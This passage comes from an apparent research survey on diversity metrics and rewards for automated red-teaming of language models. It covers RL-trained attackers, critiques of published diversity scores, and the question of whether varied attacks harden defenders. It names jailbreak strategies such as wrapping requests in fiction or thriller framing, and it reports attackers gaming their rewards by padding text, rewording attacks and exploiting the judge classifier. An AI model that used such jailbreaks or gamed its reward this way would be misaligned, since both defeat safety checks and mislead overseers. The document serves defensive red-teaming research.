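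The number of alerts per run ranged from 0 to 16. Averages were 1.8 for the first setting and 4.6 for the second, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 6.0. Bhatt and colleagues describe the variation as eightfold, but this figure is imprecise. The highest count was about 3.5 times the average for its setting, and no ratio can describe a range that starts at zero. Their main point still holds, because with five seeds the difference of 2.8 alerts between the settings has a standard error of about 2.7. The experiment therefore can't show which setting is better, though a researcher who had run only the seed that gave 16 alerts would probably have thought it could.

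These counts measure alerts, not diversity, and Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of the alerts in their experiments were false. A separate experiment counted types of attack by pooling the results of up to 100 agents run with different seeds. The first 20 agents found four types, and the other 80 found no new types, although the total number of attacks rose to 54. An average over seeds shows what to expect from one more run, while a pooled count shows what the attacker can find with many runs.

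### All attacks, valid attacks or successful attacks

Before computing a score, the red-teamer also has to decide which attacks belong in the set. Suppose an attacker writes ten texts. Five are different pieces of nonsense, three are different requests that the target model refuses, and two are copies of one request that succeeds. If different texts are at distance 1, the scores are:

| Attacks included | Number | Mean pairwise distance |
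|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.98 |
| Valid (no nonsense) | 5 | 0.90 |
| Successful | 2 | 0 |

An attacker can raise its diversity score over all attacks by producing nonsense. The diversity of its valid attacks shows how widely it searches, and the diversity of its successful attacks shows how many weaknesses it has found in this target model. The score for successful attacks also depends on the target, since a more robust one would leave fewer attacks in the set.

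Filtering outputs can have equally large effects. Qiu and colleagues removed irrelevant and incomplete responses before measuring, because incoherent text would have made the models look more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the metaphors for time in 750 responses from newer models and got an effective number of 6.23. Of these responses, 132 offered several metaphors, and most of those came from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 that gave one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. Someone who wants ideas might prefer the first figure, but the second better describes what a user gets from a direct answer.

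### OpenRT's near-zero score for Rainbow Teaming

Filtering may explain a strange result in *OpenRT*. Rainbow Teaming, which is based on a grid of risks and attack styles, scored below 0.001 for diversity against GPT-5.2, among the lowest of the methods tested. *OpenRT* concludes that Rainbow Teaming wrote nearly identical attacks for different requests.

The diversity formula in *OpenRT* averages the distances between successful attacks only. Rainbow Teaming succeeded 0.5% of the time against GPT-5.2. All the success rates in the comparison are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 attacks per method, so Rainbow Teaming probably had a single success. One attack forms no pairs, so the formula becomes 0/0. A program that returned 0 in this case would make an undefined score look like a complete lack of diversity.

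This can't explain all the near-zero scores. JOOD also scored below 0.001, but it succeeded 65% of the time, which would be about 130 attacks. *OpenRT* ran JOOD only on models that accept images. If the score was based on text alone and the text accompanying the images hardly changed, JOOD would score near zero no matter how varied its images were.

Another result casts doubt on whether *OpenRT* scored only successful attacks. The HADES method had a success rate of 0.0% against GPT-5.2 but a diversity score of 0.604. With no successful attacks there should have been no score, so *OpenRT* may have included failed attacks or used results from another run. If it included failed attacks, Rainbow Teaming's single success wouldn't explain its score, and its attacks may have been near-copies of one another.

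The published figures are poor evidence that Rainbow Teaming lacks diversity. A test on Gemini 3 Pro, where the method succeeded 73.5% of the time, would be more informative. It would also help to report the number of attacks behind each diversity score and to leave the score blank when there are fewer than two.

### How other items affect human judgements

The cosine distance between two outputs stays the same whatever else is in the set. Human judgements may not. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Sweden and Hungary were always among the choices, and only the third country changed:

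| Third country | Sweden | Hungary | Third country chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky attributed this to how people group the choices. Poland and Hungary both had communist governments at the time, so including both drew attention to politics, which made Austria seem closer to Sweden. Including Sweden and Norway drew attention to geography, which made Austria seem closer to Hungary. He called this the diagnosticity principle, meaning that a feature matters more when it helps people group the items being compared.

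Later researchers proposed a simpler explanation, substitution. Norway resembles Sweden, so when Norway is an option, some people choose it instead of Sweden, just as some choose Poland instead of Hungary, even if nobody's view of the similarities has changed. Substitution could account for most of the shift in Tversky's figures. Sweden got 49% as the only Nordic country, and Sweden and Norway together got 40%, which leaves only 9 points to explain.

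Evers and Lakens (2014) tested both explanations in *Revisiting Tversky's Diagnosticity Principle*. In preregistered replications of Tversky's studies, they found an effect in the same direction, but it averaged only 4.75%. When they changed the task so that substitution could not occur, they found no sign of the effect. The evidence that other items change perceived similarity in this way is therefore weak, but the evidence that they change people's choices is better.

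The comparison set matters most when raters choose among outputs. Suppose raters must decide whether a threat is more like an insult or a leaked home address. If a second, similar insult is added, the two insults will split the votes, and the address may come first. A red-teamer who counted votes would conclude that threats are more like leaks than insults. Rating one pair at a time avoids this vote splitting, although raters may still adjust their scale to the range of outputs they have seen. Showing every rater the same few example pairs at the start, including one very similar and one very different pair, should make ratings from different campaigns easier to compare. In odd-one-out tasks, the red-teamer can vary the third output shown with each pair so that the result doesn't depend on any one third output.

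## Diversity scores as training rewards for automated attackers

A diversity score usually describes a finished set of attacks. Developers can also add it to an automated attacker's training reward, so that the attacker learns not to repeat itself. However, the attacker may learn to raise the score without finding any new kind of failure.

### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Developers usually train attackers by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes attacks, a judge scores the target model's outputs, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attacks more likely. One common algorithm, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attacks that share a goal. Each attack gets

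advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Attacks with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. In a group of 16 attacks, eight present the request as a story, and three of these succeed. The other eight ask for a translation, and one succeeds. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the advantages total 2.3 for the stories and −2.3 for the translations. Training will make translations rarer, although they sometimes work and may expose a different weakness. If the attacker later writes 16 stories and all succeed, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not make translations more common again.

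In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in attackers they trained at Microsoft. The attackers ended up presenting almost every request as part of a thriller or crime novel. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which reinforces whatever works reliably and provides no incentive to try alternatives.

### Rewards for differing from past attacks

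*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) added two novelty terms to the reward:

reward = success − β₁ × Self-BLEU − β₂ × (average cosine similarity to past attacks) + other terms.

Here Self-BLEU measures how similar the new attack is to past ones. The developer sets the weights β₁ and β₂. The other terms keep the text fluent and close to what the attacker wrote before training.

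*DiveR-CT* (2024) identified a flaw in the embedding term. As the history grows, each new attack changes the average less, so the attacker can find one unusual attack and repeat it. Suppose there are 1,000 near-identical past attacks and the attacker finds one at distance 1 from all of them. After 100 copies of the new attack, its average distance to the history is still 1,000/1,100 = 0.91. *DiveR-CT* therefore compares each attack only with its nearest neighbours:

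novelty = −(1/k) × Σ (cosine similarity to each of the k most similar past attacks).

With k = 16, the value used in the experiments, the new attack loses all its novelty after 16 copies.

*DiveR-CT* also replaced the reward for ever more harmful outputs with a requirement that attacks reach a set level of harm on average, which lets the diversity terms count for more. At a success rate of about 69%, its attacks had a Vendi Score of 0.123 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.084 for the curiosity method.

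At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded differences in style. Their attacker writes several attacks in a row for the same goal and can see its earlier attempts. To score a new attack, they remove the directions in the embedding space that represent goals, as *CoFiBreak* later did in another way, and compute

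style novelty = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any earlier attack in the sequence).

The reward is the product of the novelty score and the scores for success, length and similarity to an example attack. Multiplying the scores discourages the attacker from neglecting any one aim. Counting only success and novelty, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for novelty gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 for both gets 0.36. Adding the scores would give 1.0 and 1.2, which are proportionally much closer.

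They tested several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, with requests for unsafe content:

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Several steps, reward for overall novelty | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
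| Several steps, reward for style novelty | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Training for success alone removed nearly all the diversity, and no reward fully restored it. The results also varied between training runs, especially for the curiosity method, whose success rate had a margin of 42 percentage points.

### Rewards for reaching new categories

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* replaces distances with a grid like the one in Rainbow Teaming. One axis has 14 risk categories, such as privacy and defamation, and the other has attack styles, such as role play and slang. In training, the attacker receives a target cell and earns a reward for writing an attack that fits it. The system stores past attacks by cell, which balances quality and variety in its training data better than an ordinary store would. It also trains several specialized attackers, because a single one often fails to cover the whole grid.

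A reworded attack stays in the same cell, so rewording alone shouldn't earn this reward. The method covered 27.6% more of the grid than the best earlier methods. But the grid was also the training target, so this result could be circular, like AutoPI's coverage of its own taxonomy. The attacker also gets no reward for finding a risk or style that isn't on the grid.

### How attackers game the reward

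A reinforcement-learning attacker will use any shortcut that raises its reward. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score just by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length. Odd wording can also raise the score, which is why the curiosity method and *DiveR-CT* both check for gibberish.

Rewording is harder to catch because it can raise diversity scores without changing the basic strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave one attacker a bonus for less predictable word choice in the opening of each attack. Its diversity by word overlap (1 − Self-BLEU) rose from 0.58 to 0.70 and its mean pairwise distance from 0.30 to 0.34, while its success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The researchers read the attacks and found more settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but the same basic strategy of placing the request in a harmless fictional or professional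 scenario. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent.

Attackers can also drift to a different goal, because changing the topic increases the distance between attacks and some goals are easier than others. Beutel and colleagues' multi-step attackers succeeded about 80% of the time according to a general harm classifier, but achieved their assigned goals only 3% of the time. In this case the drift reduced diversity, because the attackers moved toward whatever the classifier flagged most readily.

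To prevent drift, Bullwinkel and colleagues had a judge rate each attack from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the goal (*f*), use of the assigned strategy (*c*) and coherence (*h*), and rewarded

*f* × (*c* + *h*) / 200.

An attack with 9 for strategy and coherence gets 0.81 if its faithfulness is also 9, but only 0.09 if its faithfulness is 1.

| Way to raise the score | Check |
|---|---|
| Add arbitrary text | Penalize length, or compare attacks of similar length |
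| Use odd or meaningless wording | Require fluent text |
| Switch to another goal | Ask a judge whether the attack and output match the assigned goal |
| Repeat one unusual attack | Use nearest neighbours, or count near-duplicates |
| Reword a known strategy | Label the strategies, or read a sample |

The most useful general check is a second measure that the training didn't reward, because gains on the rewarded measure may not carry over to others. In Beutel and colleagues' results, the attacker rewarded for style novelty did best on style diversity, while the one rewarded for overall novelty did slightly better on overall diversity. *DiveR-CT* found a similar pattern when it rewarded distance from the whole history instead of the nearest neighbours. The mean distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but the other three diversity scores fell. All four changes were about as large as the uncertainty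 in the measurements, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The second measure also has to detect a different kind of variation from the one being rewarded. Bullwinkel and colleagues' bonus rewarded unpredictable words, but the scores for word overlap and embedding distance improved too. A red-teamer who used either score as the independent check would have concluded that the attacks had become more varied. Labels for topic or strategy are a better choice. For example, Ding and colleagues' topic score showed that one attacker had produced a long series of assassin stories in varied wording. Labelling still requires judgement, though, since a finer classification might count a crime novel and a training course as separate strategies.

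The success judge needs an independent check as well. *DiveR-CT* rescored its attacks with a harm classifier that was not used in training. The attacker trained only for success had a much lower success rate with the new classifier, which suggests it had partly learned to exploit the original.

### Attack Diversity Retention

Tava measured how quickly an attacker's outputs narrow when its reward contains no diversity term. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and the target model was Phi-4-mini, called the defender because it also trained during the experiment. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round.

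After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours from AdvBench. For each behaviour *b*, Tava computed *d*, the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) compares these distances after *u* updates with those of the untrained attacker:

ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*_b(*u*) / Σ *d*_b(0), summed over the behaviours.

A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Behaviours whose attacks were more varied at the start carry more weight. If one behaviour's distance falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and another's stays at 0.10, ADR is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, although the average of the two ratios is 0.75. One behaviour had too few valid attacks from the untrained attacker, so the sums cover the other 25.

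Before training began, Tava decided to call an attacker less diverse only if ADR and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. The success rates in this table are for the first attack on each behaviour, against the original defender:

| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | Success, untrained | Success, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
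| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12, after 24 attacker updates. Run 1 narrowly missed it at round 8, when its interval reached 0.754.

ADR declined very unevenly, so a single measurement during training is a poor guide to the overall trend. ADR rose to 1.41 after one update in run 1 and to 1.66 after two in run 2, and someone who measured only then would have concluded that training made the attacks more diverse. Later, ADR in run 1 rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again.

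Runs with similar ADR values can also have different mixes of strategies. Tava assigned each successful training attack to the most similar of seven strategy descriptions. By the last update, 79% of the successes in run 1 presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In run 3 this share was 32%, and three other strategies had between 17% and 30% each. This may be because ADR compares attacks on the same behaviour, while the shares pool all behaviours. The labels came from the same embedding model as ADR, so they aren't an independent check.

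Part of the decline in ADR reflects longer attacks. Even before training, long attacks were closer together than short ones, and by the end of training the average length had grown to between 1.2 and 2.1 times its original value. Tava therefore repeated the comparison within three length bands. The final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which suggests length explains roughly a fifth to a quarter of the measured loss. Length could explain more, because the longest band had no upper limit and contained nearly all the late pairs in two of the runs. All three length-matched intervals stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so no run would have met the criterion with this measure.

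The decision to stop also favoured a positive result. Tava ended training after round 12, partly for budget reasons, and had already seen that the intervals for all three runs were below 0.75 at update 22. ADR fluctuates, so stopping at such a moment tends to exaggerate the loss. The final checks used newly generated attacks, but these came from the same attackers and targeted the same behaviours, and 47% to 74% of the texts matched those from the preceding checkpoint.

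The evidence for some narrowing is still good, because diversity also fell by about a third on the 96 behaviours used in training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had already seen attackers narrow. The cause is less certain. ADR fell as success rose, but it fell just as consistently as the number of updates grew, and Tava had no comparison run with a fixed defender or a diversity reward.

### Training against varied defenders

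The reward that Wallace and colleagues describe for OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, has no term for diversity. It depends on whether the attack succeeds and whether it obeys the rules of the scenario. They report that in early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. They then trained it against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different types of attack.

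Suppose attack A works only on defender 1 and attack B only on defender 2. An attacker that always uses A will succeed half the time if it faces each defender equally often. GPT-Red can query the defender before it submits an attack, so it can learn to find out which attack works. But if a third attack works on both defenders, the attacker can use it every time. Training the defenders alongside the attacker helps prevent this, because they learn to resist the common attack. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip when the defender learned to resist one strategy and recover when the attacker moved to another.

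This produces variety over time and between defenders, but not necessarily against one target model. Wallace and colleagues' transfer test showed that the attacker had adapted to each of nine defenders, but it could have used only one strategy against each. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, calls it "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered". That persistence helps it find the most effective version of an attack, but it could also fill a collection with close variants. A diversity score for successful attacks on one defender would help show whether this happens, but Wallace and colleagues don't report one.

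At Microsoft, Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training once the attacker's success rate levelled off, because the defender might otherwise overfit to the attacker's few strategies. They suggest rewarding new strategies, giving the attacker a wider range of instructions, or using a varied pool of defenders, but they tested none of these.

### Whether diverse attacks make the defended model safer

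*DiveR-CT* provides the most direct evidence. It collected successful attacks from three attackers, paired them with refusals, and used them to train copies of a small model based on GPT-2. The copies trained on *DiveR-CT*'s attacks were the most resistant to three other collections of attacks, those trained on the curiosity method's attacks came second, and those trained on the success-only attacker's attacks came last. The three attackers rank in the same order by diversity.

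The more informative comparison is between *DiveR-CT* and the curiosity method, because the two attackers had about the same success rate. But they differed in more than diversity, since *DiveR-CT* was not trained to maximize harm. GPT-2 was already a very weak model in 2024, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to current models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a defender they trained against a narrow attacker:

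| Test | Attack success rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% |

The defender improved least on DAN, a set of jailbreaks unlike those in its training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may be the reason, but they didn't train a defender against a more diverse attacker to check. A competing method had an attack success rate of 10.3% on DAN with the same base model, so greater robustness was possible. The attacker's strength also mattered. The defender in the table trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, and attacks succeeded more often on all four tests when the defender had trained against a 7-billion-parameter one.

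Evidence from GPT-5.6 has the same limitation. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, those in the user's own message. This shows that training on an attacker's output can make a model very robust to that attacker, but how much the diversity of the attacks contributed is unclear because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with an equally strong but more repetitive attacker.

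Hajra and colleagues found a lower attack success rate after training on varied failures, which also supports the idea, although they varied the target model's responses and not the attacks. A more conclusive experiment would train one copy of a current model on varied attacks and another on the same number of equally effective but repetitive attacks, then test both with attacks from other sources.
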